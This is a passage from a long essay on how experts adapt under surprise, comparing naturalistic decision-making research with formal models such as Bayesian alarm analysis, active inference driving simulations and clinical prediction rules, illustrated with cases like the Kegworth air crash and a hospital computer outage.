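One such improvisation contributed to the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth on 8 January 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine as the aeroplane climbed away from London. The pilots felt severe vibration, smelled smoke and decided that the right engine was at fault. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, they disconnected the automatic throttle and pulled back the right engine's power. The smoke and shaking eased, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis, and they shut the engine down. But the damaged left engine had stopped surging because disconnecting the automatic throttle let it settle at a slightly lower speed. It failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aeroplane crashed beside the M1 motorway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

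People who want to forbid improvised tests can cite this case as strong evidence. Pulling back a throttle is quick and reversible, and the commander had full authority to do it, so the test met every standard above. It was still a bad test, because the pilots had changed two things and credited the wrong one. The result made them more confident in a mistake that the engine vibration gauges could have corrected. If they had pushed the right throttle forward again before shutting that engine down, the shaking would probably not have returned, and they might have realised that they had the wrong engine.

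But a ban would not have told the pilots which engine had failed. They needed practice reading the instruments, and the investigators found that no simulator with this aircraft's new engine display had been available for training. A pilot was therefore likely to first see abnormal readings on it in flight, while an engine was failing. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that safety depends on giving operators an accurate view of the hazards and of how their own actions move the system towards or away from the limits of safe operation. If people cannot learn this in training or ordinary work, they will have to learn it during an emergency, when a test is most dangerous.

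This reply justifies practice more than it justifies trying things out on passengers or patients. If a simulator or drill can teach the same lesson, there is little reason to learn it on the live system. But simulators include only the failures that someone thought to add. The Aloha pilots had to learn in flight how to handle a 737 that had lost part of its roof.

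## How formal models represent adaptation

Whether an improvised test is worth running depends on how likely each explanation is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The modellers' strongest argument is that a formal model makes people put numbers on these factors, so anyone can work out what follows. Data-frame theory, for example, can leave open how many surprises it takes to abandon a frame, but a programmer who models it has to choose a number, which other researchers can check against what people do.

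Klein's own firm ran into this problem when it helped turn the recognition-primed decision model into a program. Stanard, Hutton and colleagues point out in *A Computational Model of Driver Decision Making at an Intersection* that the model relies on a store of experience but does not explain how that memory works or how people judge that a situation is typical. They had to borrow a theory of memory, which nobody had needed while the model was only a diagram.

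Most formal models of adaptation belong to one of four families, which differ in how they define an expectation and in whether they provide a reason to run a test.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller compares a target r with the present state y and acts to shrink the difference, or error, e = r − y. In the simplest case the size of the action is K × e, where K sets how strongly the controller reacts. A thermostat works roughly like this, and so does a driver following another car. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use this rule for the driver's change in acceleration:

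Δa = k₁Δh + k₂(h − h*)Δt

Here h is the headway, meaning the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's speed, and h* is the headway the driver wants. If the driver wants two seconds but has one and a half, the second term is negative and the driver slows down. If the headway is also shrinking, the first term is negative too and the driver slows more sharply.

The target is the only expectation in such a model. The controller does not simulate possible futures or act to gain information, although the effect of each correction shows up in the next reading. The model fits the Aloha captain's return to flap setting 5, but it does not explain why the captain tried the flaps early.

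### Deciding with partial knowledge

In the second family, part of the situation is hidden and the person holds a probability, or belief, for each thing that might be true. Engineers call the full version a partially observable Markov decision process. After an observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief in each possible state s:

new belief in s ∝ P(o | s) × old belief in s

P(o | s) is the probability of observing o if s is true, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. If the situation can change between observations, the model first adjusts its old beliefs for how the situation may have changed, then uses the new observation. In this model, an expectation is a probability for what comes next, and a surprise is an observation that was unlikely under the leading explanation.

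The model uses backward induction to look ahead and choose an action. It starts from the last choice, finds the best option there, and carries that option's value back to the previous choice (Deng, Kellen and Hotaling, 2026, *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*).

Take an alarm at a plant. It means either a leak (probability 0.3) or a faulty sensor (0.7). Shutting down costs 20. Carrying on costs 100 if there is a leak and nothing otherwise. For a cost of 2, the operator can run a test that always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

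- Shut down at once: 20
- Carry on: 0.3 × 100 = 30
- Test, then shut down only if there is a leak: 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8

The best the operator can do is 20 without the test and 8 with it. Analysts can therefore use a formal model both to recommend an experiment and to calculate the cost below which it is worth running, which is 14 for this test.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test detects 90 per cent of leaks but also reports a leak for 10 per cent of faulty sensors. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of a leak to 0.27/0.34, or 79 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to 0.03/0.66, or about 5 per cent. The operator shuts down after a positive result and carries on after a negative one. The expected cost, including the test, is 11.8, still far below 20.

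If the test detects only 60 per cent of leaks and gives a false alarm 40 per cent of the time, the probability of a leak is still 22 per cent after a negative result. Shutting down is cheaper whenever that probability is above 20 per cent, so the operator would shut down whatever the result, and running the test would waste 2.

Bayes' rule also shows why the throttle test before the Kegworth crash was weak evidence. The shaking was about equally likely to ease whichever engine was at fault, so its easing should hardly have changed the pilots' minds. But a model would have produced the same error if its designer had not allowed for the left engine settling down.

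People do not plan quite as backward induction prescribes. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned riskier choices than they went on to make, and did so more often when the sequence of choices was longer. One of the models they test instead is a formal version of mental simulation. The person imagines one way that each of two options, i and j, might turn out, compares the results v, and adds the difference to a running preference:

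new preference = old preference + (vᵢ − vⱼ)

The person keeps imagining outcomes and adding up the resulting preferences until the total passes a threshold in either direction. Suppose an operator has no test for a leak and can only imagine what might happen. Carrying on beats shutting down by 20 in an imagined run without a leak and loses by 80 in a run with one. If each imagined run has a 0.7 chance of having no leak, an operator who stops as soon as the total passes 30 has a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of imagining two runs in a row without a leak and carrying on, although carrying on is the worse bet. A higher threshold takes more time but makes this mistake rarer. The formula thus gives a precise meaning to not having thought a plan through.

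### Remembering similar cases

Memory-based models need no list of probabilities. In instance-based learning, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues set out in 2003, a person values an action by recalling how it turned out before:

V = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Each x is the result of one remembered case, and each p is its weight in memory. The weights add up to 1, and they are larger for cases that are recent, frequent or similar to the present one. An operator who remembers ten alarms, three of them caused by leaks, would estimate the cost of carrying on at 30 if every case counted equally. But if the last several alarms were all false, the leaks might have a combined weight of only 0.1. The remembered cost of carrying on then falls to 10, which is less than the cost of shutting down, so the operator ignores the alarm. A run of harmless shortcuts could mislead a ferry crew in the same way.

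Stanard and colleagues use a similar theory of memory to model a driver approaching a traffic light. The program stores each past approach separately, with its cues, what followed, what the driver did and how well it worked. It compares the present scene with every stored case and blends the cases according to their similarity. The blend supplies an action and four yes-or-no expectations, such as whether the light is about to change. The program then samples the scene again. If the expectations hold, the simulated driver acts and the outcome becomes a new memory; otherwise, the program starts again with fresh cues. This procedure specifies every step of Klein's diagnosis loop. The model was a first attempt, based on interviews with six drivers, and it left out goals, pedestrians and the car in front. Stanard and colleagues were still testing whether it behaved like a person when they described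 it.

*Modeling the Decision Process of a Joint Task Force Commander* (Sokolowski, 2003) compared a program based on the recognition-primed model with 30 military officers. The program and the officers faced the same four decisions about a landing from the sea: where to land, when to land, how to respond to an unexpected enemy movement, and whether to continue after heavy casualties. Because the program is partly random, Sokolowski ran it 200 times, producing 30 sets of decisions each time. Of the 30 officers, 21 chose the beach called Bravo, and the program chose it an average of 21.7 times per run. The officers made 11 different choices across the four decisions. For all 11, the program's average was within 20 per cent of the number of officers who made that choice, and for six it was within 10 per cent.

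Five retired generals then looked at sets of decisions and tried to pick out the computer's. They usually said they couldn't tell. When they did choose, they were right 15 times out of 26, about what guessing would produce.

These results are weaker than they look. Four multiple-choice answers give a judge very little information. The statistical test also treated the officers' choices as exact, although another 30 officers might have chosen differently. The comparison was not fully independent either, because Sokolowski had used questionnaires from the same officers to add cues to the program, particularly for the fourth decision. The program covered one scenario, chose from a fixed list of actions and did not learn. *Command agents with human-like decision making strategies* addresses learning by building the recognition-primed model inside Soar, a general program for simulating thought.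 When Soar solves a new problem, it saves the solution as a rule for next time.

*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) compared several kinds of model on complex decisions and found that very different mechanisms simulated people's behaviour about equally well. A good fit therefore does not show that people think the way the model works. What a person knew often mattered more than which mechanism the researchers assumed. This makes it harder to defend one family of models against the others, but it supports the naturalistic researchers' practice of asking first what experts know.

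### Valuing what an action reveals

Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, treats behaviour as an effort to avoid surprise. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, apply it to driving. Their simulated driver considers many plans and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", G:

G(plan) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(beliefs after o ‖ beliefs before o)]

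E means the average over what might happen under the plan. P(o) is high for observations o that the driver prefers, such as a clear road at the speed limit, so the first term rewards plans likely to lead to those observations. D measures how far o would shift the driver's beliefs, so the second term rewards plans that remove uncertainty.

In the alarm example, information was valuable only if it could change what the operator did. The weak test that detected 60 per cent of leaks therefore had no value to the operator. It would have a little value in active inference, where information is also valuable for changing beliefs, because its result would shift the operator's beliefs slightly. People in an active inference model thus have a reason to gather information even when no decision yet depends on it.

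Engström and colleagues simulate a driver who approaches a parked bus and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. If the driver can only go straight, the car slows down until the driver can see past the bus, then speeds up. If the driver can also move sideways, the car drifts left within its lane, and the driver sees behind the bus about a second earlier. The drift follows from the formula, not from a programmed rule, because the better view outweighs a brief departure from the middle of the lane. A simulated driver who is certain that nobody is there neither slows nor moves over, so a driver who is wrongly certain has no reason to check. The simulation shows what behaviour the formula can produce, but the researchers did not compare it with real drivers passing a bus.

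Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, made that kind of comparison for emergencies. Their team at Delft University of Technology and the driverless-car company Waymo built a simulated driver that at first expects other cars to obey the rules. Surprise builds up as events depart from the driver's goals, and when it reaches a threshold the driver makes a new plan. This is one answer to the question that data-frame theory leaves open. In one run, after the car in front brakes hard, the simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to make a new plan, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake.

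The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human data on two emergencies, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane. Without changing the settings, they then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light without giving way. They compared the model with 26 people in each of two versions of this emergency. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs, and it reproduced the difference between the version where most people avoided a crash and the version where many crashed. This result is much stronger evidence for the model than its match to the first two emergencies, because the third played no part in the fitting.

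The model also offers an explanation for some of the crashes. When the oncoming car swerved in at a middling angle, most people hit it, and the simulated driver hit it in 82 per cent of runs. The simulated driver could not tell where the other car would go and half expected it to return to its own lane. Letting the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans reduced crashes to 52 per cent. A version that responded to every change immediately, without waiting for surprise to build up, avoided every crash at the red light but reacted much faster than people do.

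Removing the term that rewards reducing uncertainty hardly changed the results, since a driver seconds from a collision can do little to find out more. The close fit therefore supports the model's account of expectation and replanning but barely tests its account of experimentation. The simulated drivers also varied less than real ones, probably because they all had the same settings. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) presents a newer model of this type that adds emotional states. It signals how pleasant and how arousing a situation is, and these signals agree with earlier findings from similar situations.

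### Doctors who learn by treating

The formal model closest to the previous section's subject was based on a study in a simulated operating theatre. Jenny Rudolph watched 39 trainee anaesthetists take over the care of a 29-year-old woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, during an urgent appendix operation. The patient's oxygen level was falling. Several explanations were plausible, but the actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. The trainees could discover this only by working through treatment steps that also served as tests.

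Two trainees stalled and did almost nothing. Eleven fixated on a wrong diagnosis. Seventeen jumped from one diagnosis to the next without taking enough steps to rule any out, which Rudolph called "diagnostic vagabonding". The other nine considered about five diagnoses each and followed them through. Seven of those nine were the only trainees who fixed the breathing problem.

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, set out a model of how these patterns arise, and an earlier version, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, gives the equations. P is how plausible the leading diagnosis seems to the doctor, from 0 to 1. C is what the cues from treatment suggest. As the doctor completes more steps, C moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. But the more plausible the diagnosis already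 seems, the less weight w the doctor gives to the cues:

w = (1 − P)^γ

P then moves towards wC + (1 − w), so the doctor in effect counts any weight not given to the cues as support for the diagnosis. Meanwhile, a rival diagnosis gains plausibility, and the doctor switches to it when it becomes more plausible than the leading one.

The model's behaviour depends mostly on γ, which sets how quickly confidence shuts out evidence. If γ is 1, the difference between P and the value it is moving towards is (1 − P)C, which can never be negative. Confidence in a wrong diagnosis can then only grow, whatever happens to the patient, and the simulated doctor fixates on it. With γ at 0.5, contrary cues eventually outweigh confidence, and the doctor drops three wrong diagnoses, reaches the right one and keeps it. With γ at 0.15, the doctor stays so open to new cues that a rival diagnosis replaces even the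 right one before the treatment has had time to confirm it.

Some stubbornness helps, because a test takes time to produce a result. The model also shows that speed can make up for a lack of confidence. When the researchers kept γ at 0.15 but had the doctor carry out the steps faster, the confirming cues arrived in time and the doctor kept the right diagnosis. They warn that training people to avoid fixation may turn some of them into vagabonds. The mathematics revealed this trade-off, which a list of the trainees' errors would not have done.

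There is little evidence for these particular equations. The researchers designed the model to reproduce patterns Rudolph had already seen and did not test it on new doctors. They also acknowledge that slower generation of new ideas would produce fixation just as well, and that there are too few data to choose between the models. In their model, the doctor weighs two diagnoses at once because more than half of the trainees did, whereas Klein's expert considers one at a time. The trainees were only partway to becoming experts, so this is only weak evidence against Klein.

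### Why engineers need a model of the operator

Formal models of adaptation, even imperfect ones, help engineers verify systems in which a person and a machine share control. Verification means proving that the system can never reach a dangerous state, and the proof has to cover the person as well as the machine. Software cannot check an interview transcript, so it needs a formal description of what the person might do. If engineers assume that the person might do anything, few designs will pass unless the machine can always overrule the person. If they assume that the person always follows the procedure, the proof will not cover cases where people adapt.

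Hajnorouzi and colleagues seek a middle course by learning a model of the operator automatically. They start with a detailed simulation of a driver in ACT-R, a long-established program that models perception, memory and action in steps of about 50 milliseconds. That simulation is too complicated to verify directly, so a learning algorithm feeds it sequences of headways, records its responses, and builds a much simpler state machine that responds in the same way. The algorithm then looks for sequences on which the two models respond differently and corrects the simpler one. Because it chooses its own inputs, it can explore rare and dangerous situations that might never appear in recordings of ordinary driving. The resulting model has 13 states and 52 transitions.

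The next step treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it doesn't control, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensors. Software searches for a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front whatever those opponents do. In the strategy it found, the automation normally leaves the driver alone, gives a hint when the risk rises, and brakes when the danger is serious. At one point in the simulation, when the headway had fallen to zero and the driver chose to accelerate, the automation braked instead. If the software finds no winning strategy, the engineers know before building anything that they must either give the automation more power or learn more about the driver.

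The proof covers a 13-state machine, a simplified model of the simulated ACT-R driver, on a one-lane road. It holds for real drivers only if they behave like that machine, which always gives the same response to the same input in the same state and whose timing the researchers added by hand. They propose testing the controller against the full ACT-R driver and relearning the simple model wherever the controller fails, but they had not yet done this in their case study or tried the controller with people.

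## What formal models leave out, and how modellers reply

A proof about a 13-state machine covers only what those 13 states can represent. Critics see the same weakness in every formal model of adaptation, because organisations rely on experts most when something happens that nobody described in advance. These critics make five arguments, some much better than others.

### Causes that are not on the list

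The alarm model listed only a leak (probability 0.3) and a faulty sensor (0.7). Its best plan, with an expected cost of 8, was to pay 2 for a perfect leak test and shut down only if the test found a leak. Suppose a third cause, a pump starting to seize, can set off the same alarm, and carrying on then costs 100, as it would with a leak. The true probabilities are 0.3 for a leak, 0.5 for the sensor and 0.2 for the pump.

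When the pump is at fault, the test correctly finds no leak, so the model blames the sensor and the operator carries on. The plan's real expected cost is

2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 28,

whereas shutting down at once would cost 20. More evidence cannot correct the mistake. Bayes' rule can only scale an old belief up or down, and the model's old belief in the pump is zero. However strangely the plant behaves, it stays at zero.

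An engineer who maintains pumps would have put this one on the list, so the omission may just be careless modelling. The critics mean a deeper kind of surprise. Zvi Lanir, who studied how Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, called a surprise "situational" if it fits people's beliefs about how things work and "fundamental" if it refutes them. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* gives the example of winning a lottery, which is a situational surprise for someone who bought a ticket and a fundamental one for someone who didn't.

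Wears and Webb, in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, describe a hospital that had both kinds of surprise at once. Late one Monday a network component failed and took down almost all of the hospital's computing. Staff replaced it, then found and replaced a second broken part, but the system still would not restart. Years earlier, an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in the IT department could correct them. The outage lasted 67 hours and cost close to $4 million. Everyone knew that components could break, but the department had not imagined that it could be locked out of its own system without sabotage. The full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge. By then people had accepted the hardware explanation, and few outside the IT department took in the permissions problem.

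Modellers can reply by adding "something else" to the list of possible causes. Suppose they give it a probability of 0.01, taken from the 0.7 assigned to a sensor fault. After a clean leak test, the probability of "something else" is 0.01/0.70, or just over 1 per cent. The operator then checks a spare sensor, which gives the same abnormal reading. If the spare shares the first sensor's fault only one time in a hundred, and an unknown cause would produce this reading half the time, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.005/0.0119, or 42 per cent. If the unknown cause could do as much damage as a leak, the operator should now shut down.

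Some statistical models go further and add new causes as needed. In one common scheme, after n past alarms the chance that the next one has a new kind of cause is α/(n + α), where a higher α makes new causes more likely. With α at 1 and nine past alarms, the chance is one in ten. It shrinks as alarms accumulate but never reaches zero.

These replies answer part of the objection. A model can detect that none of the causes on its list fits, although many present models don't. But the new cause is only a label, and somebody still has to work out that a pump is seizing. The "half the time" above was also a guess, because nobody knows what an unknown cause would produce.

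No model could list every cause in advance. Devereaux and Koppl (2024) argue in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* that anyone inside a system that keeps producing novelty can theorise about it only locally, from their own point of view. That applies to experts as well as models. The hospital's IT staff were no better prepared for the changed permissions than a program would have been, but unlike a program, they could investigate and find an explanation that nobody had supplied.

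### Goals that change during the work

A feedback controller starts with a target and the alarm model with a table of costs, but people at work often revise both. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) cites research by Roth and others on scheduling military transport, in which the machine's options were usually obsolete because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed.

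However, some apparent changes of goal are easy to model. The captain at the laundry-chute fire stopped fighting the fire and began a rescue, but he presumably valued lives above the building all along. A modeller could write his original goal as "save as much of the building as possible, as long as everyone can get out". If that condition fails, getting people out becomes the goal.

Modellers at Clemson University in South Carolina made the same kind of swap during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sharkey, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Operations Research Model Use in Resilience to Fundamental Surprise*, interviewed 14 people there who had built or used planning models. When hand-sanitiser stands were scarce, the objective was to reach as many people as possible with the stock available. Once there were enough stands, covering everyone became a constraint, and the objective was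 to minimise cost.

The interviews revealed four other ways of adapting a model. Planners put new data into an old one, such as reduced capacities for every classroom. They added constraints, such as making the largest engineering classes online only. They borrowed a standard model for a new decision, such as where to put the sanitiser stands. And when the rooms could not hold everyone, they built a model from scratch to assign each student one day a week to attend each course in person. The team tried three mathematical approaches at once. One modeller called an attempt "a disaster", but the university used the finished model for two semesters.

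This is good evidence that models can be useful in a crisis that nobody modelled beforehand, but weaker evidence that models adapt, because at every step a person noticed that the old version no longer fitted and changed it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a model built before an event can cover only situational surprises, since someone has to describe a disruption before it can be included. Their evidence comes from one university, and some of them had worked on the models. Clemson had no optimisation model for its ordinary timetable, so Sharkey and colleagues treated the scheduling process as if it were one.

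A present-day model can therefore switch between goals that someone has foreseen. It has more trouble with the intentions Kimmel describes, which people flesh out only as they act, because modellers have nothing definite to write down at the start. Some changes of goal are also choices about values. Clemson could not have calculated how much risk of infection a seat in a classroom was worth. In the transport case, the planners did better when they could adjust the settings and add their own options. They then considered more solutions than they might have found alone.

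### Cues that nobody thought to include

In the opening chapter of the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Orasanu and Connolly describe a banker who woke with agonising pain in the left side of the jaw. An emergency physician suspected stress. A dentist replaced two decaying fillings on the right side, and another specialist performed a root canal. The attacks got worse until a neurologist recognised trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, in five minutes.

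A model of dental pain would have failed in the same way as the dentist, because it would have contained only dental cues. But in this story the patient changed doctors, and nobody changed their mind about which cues mattered. The chute-fire captain, who turned to the front stairs partway through, is a better example of an expert changing their mind.

The objection is serious for the models in the previous section, because their designers chose the inputs. The simulated driver can move over to see past a parked bus, but it can look only for the pedestrian that the designers put in the model. One reply is that a deep-learning system can find its own patterns in raw data such as images. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* warns that these patterns may fail when conditions no longer resemble the training data, and that some causes and effects show up only in rare combinations of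 circumstances. It also reports that in 2023 general language models were already performing remarkably well on tasks they had not been trained for. Such models have improved greatly since, so it would be rash to claim that software cannot pick up on a cue its designers never considered.

No model can use a signal it doesn't receive, though. The officer who pulled a crew out of a house before the floor collapsed had noticed that the room was strangely quiet. A program that received only temperatures and water pressures would have missed the quiet. A microphone would solve the problem only if somebody thought to install one before the fire.

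### Tools that change the job

Researchers fit models to people using today's equipment, often to help design its replacement. In the model of a driver who adjusts speed according to the gap ahead, the constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the driver reacts. Engineers could estimate both from ordinary driving and use them to design an automatic brake. But drivers who trust the brake may follow more closely or watch the road less, and the old constants would then be wrong for the new car.

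The same objection applies to naturalistic research, since interviews about past fires also describe old equipment. Alex Kirlik (2006), in *Cognitive Engineering*, uses it to argue for models. Technology changes so quickly that any one finding soon goes out of date, but a good method or model may stay useful for longer. Kirlik agrees that research should begin with observation in the field, but argues that researchers who then design a solution without first describing the problem in abstract terms often cannot tell where else it will work, and have to solve the next problem almost from scratch.

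Kirlik also wants models to describe both the person and the environment. If the car changed, engineers could then keep what they know about a driver's eyesight and reaction time and replace only the description of the car. This is an advantage over a collection of interviews, but only a trial with the new equipment can show which of the driver's habits will persist. Cognitive work analysis is meant to reduce this problem by mapping the limits of the job instead of current practice.

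### Numbers that nobody has in time

Fire commanders do not know the numerical probability of a collapse. Klein (2008) reports that people studied in the field did not estimate probabilities and values for their options, and that training and decision aids based on formal standards did not improve decisions or become widely used. These findings are a good reason not to ask a commander for numbers during a fire, but a weaker objection to working through the numbers beforehand.

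Rough numbers are also often good enough. If p is the chance of a leak in the original alarm example, the expected costs are 20 for shutting down, 100p for carrying on, and 2 + 20p for testing first. Testing is cheapest for any p between 0.025 and 0.9, so an operator only needs to know that a leak is neither very unlikely nor almost certain.

Clemson's planners worked with rough numbers too. They did not yet know how many students could sit six feet apart in each room, so for their first trials they estimated its capacity as a third of the largest class that had used it. For square rooms with movable seats, they later divided the floor area in square feet by 36 and added one for the instructor, which gave 26 people for a room of 900 square feet. They had almost four months to gather such data, and Sharkey and colleagues accept that gathering it might have been impossible with a shorter deadline.

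Leaving a cause off the list can do more harm than misjudging a probability. If there is a 0.2 chance that the pump is seizing, the plan to test for a leak costs 22 + 20p. This is more than 20 for any p, so a better estimate of the chance of a leak would not justify the plan. The argument about missing causes is therefore the most serious of the five, and the argument about missing numbers is weaker than it first appears.

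### Can a naturalistic account be wrong?

Modellers reply that naturalistic accounts are so loose that no evidence could refute them. In *The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making*, Glöckner and Betsch (2011) apply a test from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that the more a statement rules out, the more it tells us about the world. Data-frame theory does badly on this test because it allows for every response to a surprise without predicting which one will happen.

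The recognition-primed decision model does better. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, its most important claim is that, with experience, the first option a person thinks of can be a plausible one. Because of the word "can", a single example would satisfy this claim. But researchers can test a stricter version, that the first option experts think of is usually better than one picked at random. Klein and others tested this with chess players in 1995 and found that the players' first moves were much better than chance. The test could have disproved the stricter claim, and it didn't require an equation.

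In 1993 the psychologist Michael Doherty made the related complaint that naturalistic decision-making is "simply silent on what constitutes an error". Raanan Lipshitz, one of the field's founders, rejected the blanket claim but took seriously the questions behind it, including whether anyone can detect an error without hindsight. Sometimes people can, as when the officer at the plastics factory knew that the diagnosis was wrong as soon as the smoke failed to whiten on time. A formal model defines error more exactly, as choosing an option with a higher expected cost than another. By that definition, though, the operator who ignored the seizing pump made no error, because the model had left the pump out.

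The countercharge is justified for much of the field's theory. *Taking stock of naturalistic decision making* (2001), a review by Lipshitz, Klein and two colleagues, concedes that the field needs more and better evidence and has yet to confirm that its advice works. But equations don't make a theory testable if researchers can adjust them to fit any result. The simulated driver from Delft and Waymo passed a test it could have failed, because its makers fixed the settings before trying it on a new emergency. Naturalistic researchers could do the same by stating in advance which cue should change an expert's mind and how soon.

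### Woods's general rules about surprise

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has tried to find rules that hold even for surprises nobody can predict. He assumes that resources are always limited and that conditions keep changing, so every system has limits and will sometimes meet events beyond them. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) calls a system "brittle" if its performance collapses when this happens. The opposite is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch by finding new resources, relationships or ways of working.

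The central quantity is "capacity for maneuver", the room a system has left to respond. If 17 of an emergency department's 20 beds are full, and two patients arrive each hour while one leaves, the department will be full in three hours. Woods calls this saturation. Managers can see it coming and call for help without knowing why the patients are arriving. Woods (2025) applies the idea to groups of AI agents, which would also need to adapt before they ran out of room.

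Woods describes three ways systems fail to stretch. They may respond too slowly and fall behind events. During the computer outage, for example, the hospital tried to send recovering patients home sooner, but late test results delayed their discharge. Groups may work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals while making another group's job harder. Or an organisation may stick to an old approach despite evidence against it, as Woods argues NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

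The theory usefully shifts attention from predicting surprises to keeping something in reserve, but it has to be the right kind of reserve. During the outage the number of patients was normal or low, so anyone counting beds would have thought the hospital had plenty of room. But it lacked a way to keep track of patients and their test results. It found one by using the numbered wristbands it kept for mass-casualty events and sending finance staff round the building with orders and results. Nobody would have counted either as spare computing capacity beforehand, so measuring capacity for maneuver has the same problem of the incomplete list.

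Critics could also object that nothing could refute Woods's rules. According to a lecture summary from the IEEE Control Systems Society, all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility. A supporter can say that any system that survives had enough of it and any that collapses had too little. Most of the evidence comes from case studies in which the researchers already knew whether the system had succeeded or failed. To test the theory, they would have to measure graceful extensibility first and then see which systems collapse. Some companies that run large online services already deliberately break parts of their own systems to see how well staff and software cope. Their results could provide such a measure, at least for the kinds of failure they think to try.

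## When expert judgement can be trusted

Naturalistic researchers mostly study experts who did well, while other psychologists have looked for experts who did badly for more than fifty years and found many. Anyone who designs a machine to support a person's judgement needs to know how good that judgement is likely to be.

### The sceptics' evidence

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is a systematic error that such shortcuts can cause. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the first study of heuristics and biases in 1969. They asked statisticians and other specialists in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various studies would need. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that these experts followed their intuition and broke rules they certainly knew.

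Anchoring, one of the best-documented biases, is the pull of an early piece of information on later judgements. People who have just considered whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 guess a far higher average price than people who started from $30,000, with a difference of up to $35,000 between the two groups.

Anchoring also seems to affect doctors at work. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a clot in the lungs, which may be fatal. In 4 per cent of the visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure when noting the reason for the visit. All the patients already had that diagnosis, so the note added little. Yet after adjusting for differences between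 patients, doctors tested 8.8 per cent of this group for a clot, against 13.4 per cent of the other patients. They found a clot during the visit in 0.08 per cent of the group whose notes mentioned heart failure and 0.23 per cent of the others. Within 30 days, the share diagnosed with a clot was about the same in both groups, at 1.2 and 1.1 per cent, which suggests that the note delayed some diagnoses.

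The nurses did not choose their wording at random, so the doctors may have been responding to something else, such as how the patients described their own symptoms. A naturalistic researcher would say that the note supplied a frame, which directed the doctors' attention. The two traditions describe much the same process here, but the naturalistic tradition studies it mainly as a skill and the other mainly as a source of error.

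The sceptics' older and more damaging evidence comes from comparing experts with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as whether someone would become violent. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Psychologists have argued about "clinical versus statistical prediction" ever since.

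Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with mechanical rules for predicting health and behaviour. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting suicide attempts and diagnosing throat infections. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, conclude that the rules are "almost invariably equal to or superior to" expert judgement. That is accurate, though in about half the studies the rules were only equal.

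Rules win partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements, giving the test's 11 scales the weights that the clinician seemed to give them. The formula nearly always beat the clinician it imitated. If a clinician's departures from the formula are pure noise, then

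accuracy of the clinician = c × accuracy of the formula,

where each accuracy is a correlation with the true answer, and c is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the formula's. If the formula's accuracy is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the clinician's accuracy is only 0.4. A clinician whose departures reflected real insight could beat the formula, but in Goldberg's study this hardly ever happened.

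Experts and prediction rules are more evenly matched in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between doctors and rules, covering 13 medical conditions. In 36 comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar share of the people who were ill. In two, the rules missed fewer, but only by wrongly flagging more people who were well. A rule also needs a clear outcome to predict, circumstances that stay much the same and a large set of similar past cases, which nobody has for laundry-chute fires.

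### What interviews cannot show

Few naturalistic studies measure accuracy, so researchers cannot use them to answer the sceptics directly. Most of their cases come from memory. Roth and colleagues retell one from a US Army helicopter commander who was flying soldiers to capture a man in a house. Three minutes away, the commander saw a wall around the house that had not appeared in the pictures. Standard procedure was to land outside the wall, but the soldiers had no ladders and needed to act quickly, so the commander had to decide at once where it was safe to land. Someone who knows how such a mission ended may remember the cues as clearer than they were. Interviews also exclude commanders who made similar judgements and died.

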